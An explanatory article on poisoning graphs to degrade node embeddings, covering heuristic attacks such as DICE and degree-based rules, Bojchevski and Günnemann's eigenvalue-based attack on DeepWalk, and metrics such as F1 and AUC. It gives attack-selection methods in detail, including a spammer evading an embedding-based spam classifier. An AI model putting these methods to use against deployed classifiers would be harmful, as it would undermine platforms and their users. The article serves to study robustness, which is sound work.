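# How graph poisoning affects node classification, link prediction and network reconstruction

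## From a graph to embeddings to predictions

Graph poisoning means changing a graph before someone trains a model on it. The graph may be a social network, a citation network or a map of which proteins bind to which, and the change may come from an attacker or from measurement error. Many models for such data first learn a node embedding, which assigns each node a short vector so that nodes close in the graph get similar vectors. People then use the same vectors to predict the labels of unlabelled nodes (node classification), look for edges missing from the data (link prediction), or try to rebuild the graph (network reconstruction).

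All three tasks use the same vectors, but poisoning can affect them unequally. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*, Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022) found that, across nine embedding methods, poisoning harmed node classification more than network reconstruction. They did not test link prediction. Whether their finding carries over depends partly on easily overlooked details of the pipeline.

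### A graph of six nodes

In a small example graph, the nodes are six people, a to f, and an edge joins two people who know each other. The first three all know each other, as do the last three, and c also knows d, so there are seven edges. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per person, with a 1 where two people share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, so the row for c is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0). A node's degree is its number of edges, which is 3 for c and d and 2 for everyone else. The labels are chess for a, b and c, and rowing for d, e and f. Six of the seven edges join people with the same label.

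Goyal and Ferrara (2017), in *Graph Embedding Techniques, Applications, and Performance*, define an embedding as a map from each node to a vector with far fewer dimensions than the graph has nodes, while preserving some measure of proximity. They distinguish two basic measures. First-order proximity is the weight of the edge between two nodes (here 1 or 0). Second-order proximity is the similarity of their neighbourhoods, so a and d have some second-order proximity because they share the neighbour c, even though no edge joins them.

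A two-dimensional embedding of the example might put a and b at (1.0, 0.1), c at (0.9, 0.4), d at (0.4, 0.9), and e and f at (0.1, 1.0). The chess players are in one corner, the rowers are in another, and the two people who connect the groups are in between.

### Three tasks on the same vectors

For node classification, an ordinary classifier takes one node's vector at a time. Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, trained one yes-or-no logistic regression model per label on the nodes whose labels they kept. In the example, the classifier needs only the rule that a larger first coordinate means chess.

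The link-based tasks need a score for each pair of nodes. The simplest is the dot product, which is 1.01 for a and b, 0.72 for c and d, and only 0.20 for a and e. A more flexible scorer multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and passes the result to logistic regression, which learns a weight for each coordinate. On a Facebook friendship graph, Grover and Leskovec's DeepWalk vectors gave an AUC (the chance that a true edge outscores a non-edge) of 0.968 with the elementwise product and 0.724 with the average of the two vectors. The average is limited because a linear score on it is a sum of one term per node. The scores of the friendships (a, b) and (e, f) must therefore add up to the same total as those of the strangers (a, e) and (b, f), so no choice of weights can rank both friendships above both pairs of strangers.

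Reconstruction and link prediction can share such a scorer, but they test it on different edges. In reconstruction, most of the tested edges were in the graph that produced the embedding. Tsitsulin, Mottin and colleagues (2018), in *VERSE*, tested reconstruction by ranking all other nodes by their similarity to a given node, connecting that node to the top *k*, where *k* is its degree, and counting how many of those connections were right. In link prediction, the tested edges were absent from training. Grover and Leskovec removed half the edges at random, while keeping the remaining graph connected, and mixed them with an equal number of unconnected pairs. Tsitsulin and colleagues instead split the data by time, learning vectors from co-authorships up to 2014 and predicting the new ones of 2015 and 2016.

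A list of the training edges would reconstruct the graph perfectly but predict no new links. Embeddings partly memorise those edges and partly generalise from them, and the balance depends on what the method preserves. On the co-authorship graph, the default version of VERSE recovered 74.3% of neighbours. A variant with a similarity measure selected by cross-validation used adjacency alone for reconstruction and recovered 98.9%. Selecting the measure this way raised link prediction accuracy only from 85.7% to 86.2%. Goyal and Ferrara note that more embedding dimensions can improve reconstruction, while fewer may help link prediction if the model captures only local connections.

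### Families of embedding method

**Random walks.** DeepWalk (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) treats a graph like a text. It starts several walks at every node, each moving to a random neighbour at every step, and treats each walk as a sentence whose words are nodes. A language model called skip-gram then adjusts each node's vector to predict the nodes within a fixed window on either side of it in the walk. node2vec biases the walk. After a move from t to v, it weights a return to t by 1/p, a step to another neighbour of t by 1, and a step further from t by 1/q. On the characters of *Les Misérables*, a q of 0.5 grouped people by subplot, while a q of 2 grouped them by role, such as those who link one subplot to another. VERSE fits the vectors to an explicitly chosen distribution of each node's similarity to all others. The default is personalised PageRank, which is where a walk that keeps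 restarting at the node tends to be. LINE is usually grouped with these methods because its objective resembles skip-gram, but *Improving Skip-Gram based Graph Embeddings via Centrality-Weighted Sampling* (2019) notes that it takes no walks. It uses each node's direct neighbours, learns one set of vectors for first-order proximity and one for second-order proximity, and joins the two.

**Matrix factorisation.** These methods write similarities between nodes into a large matrix and approximate it by a product of two thin ones, whose rows serve as embeddings. The border with the first family is thinner than it looks. Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, proved that, as walks grow long, DeepWalk trained with negative sampling (random nodes serving as counterexamples) implicitly factorises

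$$\log\left(\frac{\mathrm{vol}(G)}{kT}\sum_{r=1}^{T}(D^{-1}A)^{r}\,D^{-1}\right)$$

Here D is the diagonal matrix of degrees, vol(G) is their sum, T is the window size and k is the number of counterexamples per true pair. The logarithm applies to each entry. The r-th power of $D^{-1}A$ holds the probabilities of getting from one node to another in r random steps. NetMF approximates the matrix above and factorises it directly. Second-order LINE is the case T = 1. GraRep factorises a separate matrix for each number of steps and concatenates the results. HOPE factorises a similarity matrix such as the Katz index, which counts paths of every length and gives longer ones less weight. M-NMF keeps its factors non-negative and builds community structure into the factorisation.

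**Autoencoders.** SDNE passes each node's row of the adjacency matrix through a neural network with a narrow middle layer and trains the network to reproduce the row. The middle layer's values are the node's embedding. Nodes with similar neighbours have similar rows, so they get similar vectors. *Benchmarks for Graph Embedding Evaluation* (2019) explains that SDNE adds an objective from an older method, Laplacian Eigenmaps, which penalises the distance between the vectors of connected nodes. SDNE therefore captures both direct connections (first-order proximity) and shared neighbours (second-order proximity).

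**Graph neural networks** also take node features as input, such as the words in each paper of a citation graph. In the best-known version, the graph convolutional network, each layer averages a node's vector with those of its neighbours and applies a learned transformation. Training usually uses the known labels, so a single optimisation produces both the embedding and the classifier. The other three families normally learn without labels, so one set of vectors can serve several tasks, as Perozzi and colleagues stress.

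Assigning each family a task would be a mistake, because a method's ranking can change between studies. In *RESTORE* (2023), which compared methods by reconstruction, HOPE was the best at recovering direct edges, but it did worst of the methods Tsitsulin and colleagues tried on their co-authorship graph. The two studies used different graphs and scoring, and either difference could reverse the ranking.

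### Poisoning, budgets and kinds of attack

Poisoning changes the graph before training, while a test-time perturbation changes it afterwards, with the model's parameters held fixed. A test-time perturbation has little effect on a method like DeepWalk, because the trained model is a table of vectors that stays the same after an edge is edited, until someone retrains it. A graph neural network, by contrast, uses the graph again each time it makes a prediction. In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) therefore attacked unsupervised embeddings through the training graph, and retrained the embeddings after every attack before measuring the damage.

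The budget b is the number of changed edges as a fraction of the edges in the clean graph. Adding one edge to the six-person example gives b = 1/7, or about 0.14. Papers may count edges differently, which can confuse comparisons. Bojchevski and Günnemann list 7,336 edges for the citation graph Citeseer, while Mara and colleagues list 3,668, because Bojchevski and Günnemann count each edge in both directions. Bojchevski and Günnemann still calculate percentages from the smaller number, so 250 flips come to 6.8%. When Mara and colleagues rewire an edge, they delete it and reconnect one of its ends elsewhere. This counts as one change in the budget but alters two pairs of nodes.

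To simulate errors, Mara and colleagues connect pairs of nodes or delete edges uniformly at random, but keep any edge whose removal would leave a node with none. Adversarial edits are instead chosen to do damage. A heuristic attack follows a simple rule, such as deleting the edges between the best-connected nodes. An optimised attack estimates how much each possible change would raise some loss and makes the changes with the largest estimated increases. Either kind of attack can be global, meant to degrade the whole graph's embeddings, or targeted at a particular node or set of pairs.

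### Where a false edge gets in

Suppose someone adds a false edge between a, who plays chess, and e, who rows. This does some harm to every pipeline, because they all start from the embedding, but the effect spreads further in methods that use walks to capture wider structure. With a window of one step, as in LINE, the number of chess–rowing pairs that count as neighbours rises from one to two. With a window of two steps, DeepWalk's matrix, before taking logarithms, already had non-zero similarities for five of the nine such pairs, and the new edge raises that to eight, all except b and f.

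In node classification the damage enters only through the vectors. The vector for a drifts towards the rowers, but a still carries the label "chess", and so the classifier trains on displaced points with correct labels. If many points have shifted in a similar way, the classifier can move its boundary to suit. Fake followers are the everyday case, and Bojchevski and Günnemann mention how easily spammers create them. A platform might sort accounts into genuine and spam by their embeddings, with moderators' past decisions as labels. A spammer who collects links to ordinary accounts moves closer to them in the embedding, while the moderators' decisions stay as they were. (Brand-new fake accounts would add nodes as well as edges. The experiments discussed here keep the nodes fixed, so they match a spammer working through accounts that already exist.)

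Poisoning affects network reconstruction in two ways. In Mara and colleagues' version, the scorer learns from edges and non-edges of the poisoned graph and is then tested on a sample of pairs labelled from the clean graph. The pair (a, e) therefore distorts the vectors and also enters the scorer's training set as a true edge. Mara and colleagues cite this double impact as a reason the task's robustness is interesting.

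Adding edges corrupts the scorer's training labels much more than deleting them does. The Facebook graph has 4,039 nodes and 88,234 edges, so at b = 0.2 an attacker can add or delete about 17,600 edges. Adding that many makes one in six of the scorer's positive examples false. Deleting that many puts the removed edges among some eight million non-edges, so a uniform sample of training non-edges would contain about 0.2% wrong labels. When the attacker only adds edges, the graph used to produce the embedding still contains every true edge.

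Reconstruction applies most naturally to graphs that contain accidental errors rather than deliberate changes. For example, a laboratory's assay for protein interactions may miss some and report others that don't exist, and the laboratory wants to recover the real network from the embedding. Grover and Leskovec were thinking of such networks, and of sensor networks, when they tested node2vec with missing and spurious edges, but they scored that test on node classification.

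In link prediction, exposure to poisoning depends on how the scorer is trained and on what data. Bojchevski and Günnemann give the example of an attacker who wants a shop to recommend an item to a certain user, and who adds or removes connections between other users and items in the shop's graph. In their experiment, they withheld a set of target pairs, barred the attacker from changing those pairs, and scored them by dot product. This scorer has no training labels, so poisoning can affect it only through the embeddings. In Tsitsulin and colleagues' test on the social network VK, the scorer learned from half of the friendships that formed after the first snapshot. Poisoning that snapshot would have corrupted the embeddings but not the scorer's labels. If a scorer takes its positive examples from the poisoned training graph, however, both its embeddings and its labels are affected, as in reconstruction.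 The order of steps also matters, because if an experimenter poisons the graph before withholding edges, some of the false edges will end up in the test set and a model will score higher for predicting them.

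## Choosing which edges to change without aiming at a task

An attacker who wants to make an embedding worse for every use has no single task's errors to guide the choice of edges. The attacker can instead choose them by a simple rule about the graph, or try to increase the loss that the embedding method minimises.

In papers on graph attacks, "non-targeted" often means something slightly different from "not aimed at a task". *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) defines a non-targeted attack as one that lowers a model's performance across the whole test set rather than causing an error on one chosen node. Such an attack can still be designed only for node classification. Rules based on degree and attacks on the embedding's own loss do not depend on a task. Rules that use node labels are a borderline case because node classification predicts those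 labels.

### Random changes and rules based on degree

Mara and colleagues compared fourteen heuristic attacks. They accept that optimised attacks do more harm, but heuristics are cheap to compute, work on any embedding method without tailoring, and have targets that are easy to explain. Twelve of the fourteen come in pairs, with one rule for adding edges and a matching one for deleting them:

| Basis of the rule | Edges to add | Edges to delete |
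|---|---|---|
| Random | Any unconnected pair | Any edge, unless it is a node's last |
| Degree | From a random node to a node picked in proportion to its degree | Those with the largest sum of degrees |
| Preferential attachment | Between two nodes, both picked in proportion to degree | Those with the largest product of degrees |
| Assortativity | Between nodes of similar degree | Between nodes of similar degree |
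| Disassortativity | Between nodes of very different degree | Between high-degree and low-degree nodes |
| Label | Between different labels | Within one label |

The other two are random rewiring and DICE, which mixes the two label rules.

Random additions change a graph's structure more than one might expect, because most unconnected pairs in a sparse graph come from different regions. Most random additions therefore create shortcuts between parts of the graph that were only loosely connected. In the six-person example, all eight unconnected pairs consist of a chess player and a rower, so every possible addition connects the two groups. With seven equally common labels, a random pair would have different labels six times out of seven. Random deletion removes each kind of edge in proportion to how common it is, so in the example it will usually remove an edge within one of the groups. Random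 rewiring combines the two effects while keeping the number of edges constant.

The degree rules change edges at the graph's hubs. Deleting edges by the sum or by the product of the two degrees often gives similar results, but the sum favours edges with one very large hub. An edge between nodes of degrees 10 and 1 has a sum of 11 and a product of 10, while an edge between two nodes of degree 5 has a sum of 10 and a product of 25. In the example graph, the edge between c and d ranks first by both sum and product. But deleting it would split the graph, which Mara and colleagues' sorted deletions avoid, so the attacker moves on to one of the four edges that join c or d to their own group.

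This ban on disconnecting the graph restricts deletions most when the graph is sparse. A connected graph of n nodes needs at least n − 1 edges. Citeseer has 2,110 nodes and 3,668 edges, so an attacker can delete at most 1,559 edges (43%) without disconnecting it. In PolBlogs, a much denser graph of links between political blogs, the limit is 93%.

When adding edges, the degree rule gives ordinary nodes new links to hubs, while preferential attachment mostly links hubs to each other. (In discussing their results, Mara and colleagues describe the degree rule as connecting nodes with similar degrees. That description fits the assortativity rule better than it fits their own definition of the degree rule.)

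Assortativity is the tendency of nodes to connect to others of similar degree. Mara and colleagues score an edge by expressing the degree at each end as the number of standard deviations above or below the mean, then multiplying the two values. The score is positive for two hubs or two low-degree nodes, and negative for one of each. In the six-person graph, with the mean taken over the ends of edges, (c, d) scores 1.33, (a, b) and (e, f) each score 0.75, and the other four edges each score −1. The average of the seven scores, −0.17, is the graph's assortativity coefficient.

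The names of these rules match their effect on the coefficient only when they add edges. The assortativity rule raises the coefficient when it adds edges, because it joins similar nodes, but lowers it when it deletes edges, because it removes those with the highest scores. The disassortativity rule lowers the coefficient when it adds edges and raises it when it deletes them. The disassortativity rule's deletions affect low-degree nodes most, because losing one edge removes half the neighbourhood of a node with two edges but only 2.5% of the neighbourhood of a hub with forty.

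Since the degree, preferential attachment, assortativity and disassortativity deletions work down a sorted list, they produce the same poisoned graph every time. All the other attacks involve random draws, so Mara and colleagues normally ran each one three times.

### Rules that use labels

The best-known of these rules, DICE ("Disconnect Internally, Connect Externally"), began as a way for a group to hide from community-detection algorithms, which look for sets of nodes with many edges inside and few leading out. In *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) suggested that members divide a fixed number of link changes between cutting links among themselves and adding links to outsiders. On Facebook, this would mean unfriending some members and sending friend requests to people outside the group. In tests with seven detection algorithms,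 DICE hid the group with varying success, and the balance between cutting and adding made little difference. The balance still matters to the members, who lose real links when they cut them instead of adding new ones as camouflage.

Research on node classification kept the name but replaced the single community with the labels of the whole graph. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, chose at random for each change whether to delete an edge between two nodes of the same label or add one between nodes of different labels. Mara and colleagues use the same version. (They credit it to Bojchevski and Günnemann's paper on node embeddings, which does not contain it.)

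Each kind of edit lowers the graph's homophily. In the six-person graph, deleting one edge within a group and adding one between the groups cuts the share of edges within a group from 86% to 71%. If labels follow the communities in the graph, DICE also makes those communities less distinct, which may harm tasks that never use the labels. In a heterophilic graph, where most edges already join different labels, the same edits strengthen that pattern.

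DICE requires a lot of knowledge. In their experiments, Zügner and Günnemann gave it the true labels of every node, including the test nodes. The competing attacks had less information, except for one reference version that received the same labels. They then changed 5% of the edges, embedded the poisoned graphs with DeepWalk and trained a classifier on the vectors. The share of misclassified nodes rose from 20.3% to 22.8% on the citation graph Cora-ML, from 34.8% to 39.1% on Citeseer, and from 5.3% to 10.2% on PolBlogs. DICE is a convenient baseline because it does moderate damage with almost no computation. *DeepRobust* (2020), which describes a software library of attacks and defences, calls it a widely used baseline for untargeted attacks. *VGFL-SA* (2025), which presents an attack built on contrastive learning, still compares that attack with DICE and with random edits.

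The name DICE now covers several procedures. In *Node Copying for Protection Against Graph Neural Network Topology Attacks* (2020), the attacker cuts a fixed fraction of each attacked node's edges at random and replaces them with the same number of edges to nodes with other labels. An attacked node with four edges might lose two and gain two, so checking only its degree would not reveal the change. *GraphAttacker* (2021) also rewires edges around a single target node, and uses DICE as a baseline against both link prediction and node classification. A reported result for DICE therefore means little without the exact rule used to change edges.

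### Turning DeepWalk's loss into a formula

None of these rules takes the embedding into account. Bojchevski and Günnemann designed an attack that does, by choosing the changes that most increase DeepWalk's own loss. They assumed an attacker who knows the whole graph and the model, and posed a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\hat A}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\hat A,\,Z^*(\hat A)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad Z^*(\hat A)=\arg\min_{Z}\ \mathcal{L}(\hat A,\,Z)$$

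Here $\hat A$ is the adjacency matrix of the poisoned graph, which may differ from the clean one in a fixed number of node pairs, and Z holds the embeddings. On the inner level, the method fits the best embeddings it can to the graph it receives, while on the outer level the attacker looks for the graph that even those embeddings fit badly.

Testing every possible edge change is impractical. The 2,810-node version of the citation graph Cora has about 3.9 million node pairs, so testing each single flip (adding an absent edge or deleting a present one) would mean training DeepWalk 3.9 million times. An attacker can't simply follow the gradient of the loss either, because DeepWalk learns from randomly sampled walks, and sampling is not differentiable.

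Bojchevski and Günnemann removed the inner level using the factorisation that Qiu and colleagues proved for DeepWalk. The proof starts from a result on word embeddings. For each pair of words, skip-gram with negative sampling implicitly fits the logarithm of how often the two occur together relative to chance, minus log k, where k is the number of counterexamples per true pair. On a graph, these frequencies follow from random-walk theory. A long walk spends a fraction $d_i/\mathrm{vol}(G)$ of its time at node i, where $d_i$ is the node's degree and vol(G) is the sum of all degrees. The probability that the walk is at i, and r steps later at j, is that fraction times $(P^r)_{ij}$, where $P=D^{-1}A$ holds the one-step probabilities. If the two visits were independent, the probability would be $d_i d_j/\mathrm{vol}(G)^2$. Dividing the actual probability by this one, averaging over the T distances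 in the window, and dividing by k gives the (i, j) entry of M, the matrix whose logarithm DeepWalk factorises.

In the six-person graph, with a window of two steps and one counterexample, the entry for a and b is 2.33, so they occur together 2.33 times as often as expected by chance. The entry for a and d is 0.39, and the entry for a and e is zero because no walk gets from one to the other within two steps. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Bojchevski and Günnemann replace every entry below 1 with 1, whose logarithm is 0.

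The proof assumes an undirected and connected graph that is not bipartite, and walks of unlimited length. It also lets the score of each pair vary freely, which would take many more dimensions than people use in practice. Bojchevski and Günnemann deal with the limited number of dimensions through a singular value decomposition. This writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight called its singular value, and sorts them from heaviest to lightest. An embedding with m dimensions keeps the m heaviest patterns. The best achievable loss depends on the ones it discards:

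$$\mathcal{L}_{1}(A)=\Big(\sum_{p>m}\sigma_p^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the p-th largest singular value. The attacker can now compute the loss on any graph without sampling a walk or training an embedding. In this form, the attack moves weight into patterns that the embedding has no room for, so that m dimensions capture less of what the walks would show.

### Estimating what one flip does

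Recomputing the singular values for every possible flip would still take too long on a large graph. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore set the logarithm aside, since they knew of no way to predict its effect on the singular values, and worked with the matrix M itself. Apart from a constant factor, M is built from the solutions of

$$Au=\lambda Du$$

A solution u of this equation gives each node a number, and the average of that number over a node's neighbours equals λ times the node's own. If λ is close to 1, neighbours have similar values, as when u is positive in one community and negative in another. If λ is negative, neighbours tend to have opposite signs.

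Suppose an attacker flips the pair (i, j), and let Δw be +1 for an addition and −1 for a deletion. The eigenvalue λ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta\lambda\approx\Delta w\,\big(2u_iu_j-\lambda(u_i^2+u_j^2)\big)$$

provided the pattern is scaled so that $u^{\top}Du=1$. The formula comes from a standard approximation in which the pattern u stays fixed while the graph changes, so that Δλ is $u^{\top}(\Delta A-\lambda\,\Delta D)u$. A flip changes two entries of the adjacency matrix, (i, j) and (j, i), which together give $2u_iu_j$. It also changes the degrees of i and j, which gives the two squares. (On Bojchevski and Günnemann's conference poster, the degree term has a plus sign. The minus sign in the paper is correct.)

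When λ is close to 1, the bracket is close to $-(u_i-u_j)^2$. Adding an edge therefore lowers such an eigenvalue most when the two nodes have very different values, for example because they belong to different communities. Deleting an edge between two such nodes raises it. Once the attacker has solved the equation for the clean graph, each estimate takes a few multiplications, whereas recomputing the eigenvalues exactly would mean solving a new problem for each flip.

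### The formula on six nodes

The six-person graph consists of two triangles joined by the edge between c and d. Its largest eigenvalue is 1, as in every connected graph, and the corresponding pattern has the same value for every person. The second-largest eigenvalue is (1 + √73)/12, or about 0.795. Its pattern separates the two triangles, with values of 0.315 for a and b, 0.186 for c, −0.186 for d, and −0.315 for e and f.

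Suppose the attacker adds an edge between a and e. The first term of the formula is 2 × 0.315 × (−0.315), or −0.198. The second is 0.795 times the sum of the two squares, or 0.158. The estimated change is therefore −0.356, which would take the eigenvalue down to 0.440. An exact calculation gives 1/√3, or 0.577, so the true fall is only 0.218. Deletions show errors of the opposite kind:

| Flip | Estimated change in the second eigenvalue | Exact change |
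|---|---|---|
| Add (a, e) | −0.356 | −0.218 |
| Delete (c, d) | +0.124 | +0.205 |
| Delete (a, b) | −0.041 | −0.058 |

The formula gets the directions right and puts the three flips in the right order of size, but the sizes themselves are poor.

The error in the first row has two causes. The new edge raises $u^{\top}Du$ from 1 to 1.198, and the formula corrects for this only roughly. Rescaling properly while keeping the old pattern would give an eigenvalue of 0.498. The rest of the error arises because the pattern changes. In the poisoned graph, the value for a falls from 0.315 to 0.204, the same as for c, since both now have a neighbour in the other group.

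On a large graph, the absolute error is far smaller. The scaling makes the squared values, each multiplied by its node's degree, add up to 1. That total is spread over 14 edge ends in the example and almost 16,000 in Cora, so a typical squared value in Cora is about 1/16,000. A single flip there usually moves an eigenvalue by a few ten-thousandths at most, except for patterns concentrated on a handful of nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann compared estimated and exact eigenvalues for 5,000 random flips on Cora and found differences several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues.

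This check is less demanding than it sounds, because on a graph of that size even an estimate of no change would be close. The error relative to the size of the change does not necessarily shrink to zero as the graph grows. For example, adding a third edge to a node with two changes its neighbourhood by half, however many other nodes there are. An attacker needs the estimates to identify the most damaging flips, which Bojchevski and Günnemann tested separately.

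### From eigenvalues to a set of edges

The attacker repeats the estimate for all the patterns and combines the results into a substitute for the true loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{3}=\frac{\mathrm{vol}(G)+2\Delta w}{kT}\Big(\sum_{p>m}\tilde\sigma_p^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \tilde\sigma_p=\frac{1}{d_{\min}}\Big|\sum_{r=1}^{T}\tilde\lambda_p^{\,r}\Big|$$

Here $\tilde\lambda_p$ is an estimated eigenvalue after the flip, and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest degree in the poisoned graph. The values $\tilde\sigma_p$, sorted from largest to smallest, are upper bounds on the singular values of M without its constant factor, apart from the small error in the estimated eigenvalues.

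A two-dimensional embedding of the six-person graph keeps the patterns for the eigenvalues 1 and 0.795, so its loss depends on the other four, and lowering the second eigenvalue is not in itself the attacker's goal. With a window of five steps and exact eigenvalues, adding (a, e) slightly shrinks the discarded part, from 0.661 to 0.648 before multiplying by the factors in front. The substitute loss still rises by about 12%, because the total degree rises from 14 to 16. But every addition raises the total degree by two, so the differences in loss between additions come almost entirely from the discarded eigenvalues.

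For deletions, Bojchevski and Günnemann set aside one random edge at each node, so that no node would end up isolated, and scored the rest. For additions, they sampled 20,000 unconnected pairs of nodes as candidates. They then made as many of the highest-scoring flips as the budget allowed. This greedy procedure scores each flip on its own, ignoring how flips might interact. Recomputing the exact eigenvalues from time to time did not help. Estimating the eigenvalue changes took a few seconds on their graphs.

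Additions worked better when Bojchevski and Günnemann chose them indirectly. They first added several times as many random candidate edges as the budget allowed, then used their deletion scores to choose which to remove, leaving only the permitted number of new edges.

They also tried a gradient-based attack, which keeps the logarithm and estimates the change in the discarded singular values from the old patterns of the logged matrix. It then computes how the loss would respond to a very small change in an edge's weight. This is of limited use because a real flip changes the weight from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The calculation also requires the full matrix of all node pairs in memory.

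Bojchevski and Günnemann drew 20,000 random candidates on Cora and correlated each version's estimates with the true loss, which includes the logarithm. With 32 dimensions, the correlation was 0.90 for the eigenvalue formula and 0.11 for the gradient version. The eigenvalue formula was also much better with 64 and 128 dimensions. Dropping the logarithm evidently reduces accuracy much less than treating a whole edge as a tiny change.

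### How much damage the attack did

In the main experiments, Bojchevski and Günnemann retrained 64-dimensional DeepWalk embeddings on poisoned versions of Cora, Citeseer and PolBlogs, then trained logistic regression on the embeddings. They compared their attack with flipping edges at random, picking edges by the sum of their endpoints' degrees, and deleting edges by eigenvector centrality, which is high for edges that touch other central edges.

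When deleting edges, the attack raised the loss much more than these heuristics did. On Cora, it caused up to about 5% more damage to classification than the strongest heuristic. On PolBlogs, adding 6% more edges, or about 1,000 links, lowered classification performance by more than 23%. Deleting edges there did less harm, perhaps because the graph is so dense that many other links between the same groups of blogs remain.

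Bojchevski and Günnemann used node classification here only as a proxy for embedding quality. They state that the general attack was not meant to damage classification, and they chose the edges without using labels. The 23% therefore shows that an attack on the embedding can hurt classification badly without aiming at it, but it doesn't indicate whether the link-based tasks would have suffered more or less on the same poisoned graph.

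DeepWalk's loss is also an imperfect proxy for damage to a task. Among the heuristics, the degree rule raised the loss the most but did not harm classification the most. One poisoned graph can therefore produce embeddings that fit worse overall than another's but keep more of the structure that separates the labels. For that reason, Bojchevski and Günnemann used different losses when they targeted a particular node's label or chosen links.

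A real attacker seldom controls the whole graph. To simulate this, Bojchevski and Günnemann randomly put 10%, 25% or 50% of the nodes in Cora off limits and discarded every candidate edge that touched one of them. With half the nodes off limits, only about a quarter of all node pairs remain available. The attack grew weaker as more nodes were off limits, but it still damaged the embeddings and did better than the heuristics.

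### Do the chosen edges harm other models?

The attack uses DeepWalk's factorisation, and an attacker may not know which method the victim uses. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore deleted the edges selected by their formula and trained several other models on the result. The following changes in F1, a measure of classification quality, are percentages relative to the clean graph after 500 deletions, which are 6.3% of the edges in Cora and 13.6% of those in Citeseer:

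| Model | Cora, optimised attack | Cora, centrality rule | Citeseer, optimised attack | Citeseer, centrality rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, by factorisation | −5.22 | −0.71 | −9.68 | −2.15 |
| DeepWalk, by skip-gram | −4.71 | −1.22 | −11.47 | −2.33 |
| node2vec | −3.48 | −0.64 | −10.24 | −1.01 |
| Spectral embedding | −4.57 | −0.51 | −4.57 | +0.38 |
| Label propagation | −8.95 | −2.69 | −6.27 | −3.15 |
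| Graph convolutional network | −2.33 | −0.64 | −8.61 | −1.40 |

The attack works with a matrix, while standard DeepWalk samples walks of limited length and trains a skip-gram model on them. The two DeepWalk rows show whether the attack still works despite this difference. It harmed the skip-gram version about as much as the factorised one on Cora and somewhat more on Citeseer, so on these datasets it also works against standard DeepWalk.

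The attack's transfer to node2vec and spectral embedding is not very surprising, because node2vec also learns from random walks and spectral embedding uses eigenvectors of a matrix closely related to the one under attack. The last two rows are stronger evidence that the attack removes something generally useful. Label propagation learns no embedding and only spreads the known labels along edges, yet it lost more on Cora than any other model.

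The results for the graph convolutional network are noisier. On Cora, the optimised attack caused a loss of 3.34% after 250 deletions but only 2.33% after 500. The centrality rule caused a larger loss (6.33%) at 250 deletions, the only one of the 24 comparisons at the two budgets in which it did better than the optimised attack.

If the most damaging edges shared an obvious feature, an attacker could use it to choose edges and a defender could use it to filter them out. Bojchevski and Günnemann looked for such a feature in the top 1,000 edges that their attack selected on Cora. These edges joined nodes of low, medium and high degree, and did not clearly differ in centrality from the remaining edges. This helps explain why the degree and centrality heuristics did so much worse. Neither check used node labels, so the chosen edges could still follow a label-based pattern like that of DICE.

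## How damage is measured, and how the measure can mislead

Bojchevski and Günnemann measured damage to classification with F1, while studies of link-based tasks usually report AUC or average precision, so comparing damage across tasks means comparing numbers on different scales. AUC also changes little when an attacker adds thousands of false edges.

### Scores for labels

A label's precision (P) is the share of nodes the classifier gives that label that actually have it, and its recall (R) is the share of nodes with that label that the classifier finds. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Micro F1 adds up the right and wrong predictions for all labels and computes a single F1 from the totals. If every node has one label and the classifier predicts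 one label per node, each mistake is a false positive for one label and a false negative for another, so micro F1 equals accuracy.

Suppose a club has 90 chess players and 10 rowers, and a classifier labels everyone a chess player. Its micro F1 is 0.90. Its F1 is 0.95 for chess and 0 for rowing, so its macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.47. Poisoning that ruins predictions only for rare labels can therefore leave micro F1 almost unchanged.

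Studies of targeted attacks usually report an attack success rate. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, start from nodes that the model classifies correctly on the clean graph and count how many it gets wrong after the attack. They also use the classification margin, which is the model's score for a node's true label minus its highest score for any other label. If poisoning lowers a node's margin from 0.15 to 0.02, the prediction is still right, so F1 and the success rate stay the same, but a slightly stronger attack would probably make it wrong.

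Success rates depend heavily on the choice of targets. Many earlier studies took the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and twenty others at random. Ngo and colleagues argue that this underrepresents high-degree nodes, which are harder to attack, and so inflates success rates. They used 50 targets, including the ten with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest. With a budget of one change per target on Cora, the Nettack attack made a graph convolutional network misclassify 29.6% of the targets when the model stayed fixed, and 33.5% when they retrained it on the poisoned graph. Some of the extra misclassifications may come from the retraining itself, since training involves chance and ten of the targets were barely classified correctly before the attack.

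### Scores for links

Scores for link-based tasks start from a ranked list of node pairs. Suppose a model ranks six pairs, and the three true edges are in places 1, 3 and 4:

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Share of the nine comparisons between an edge and a non-edge that the edge wins, ties counting half | 0.78 |
| Average precision | Mean of the precision at each true edge (1/1, 2/3 and 3/4) | 0.81 |
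| Precision at 2 | Share of true edges among the top two pairs | 0.50 |
| Hits@1 | Share of true edges that score above the best non-edge | 0.33 |
| Hits@2 | Share of true edges that score above the second-best non-edge | 1.00 |

Hits@k depends on how many non-edges the experimenter includes. For Hits@50, a true edge must score higher than all but 49 of the non-edges, which is easy when there are a hundred of them and very hard when there are eight million.

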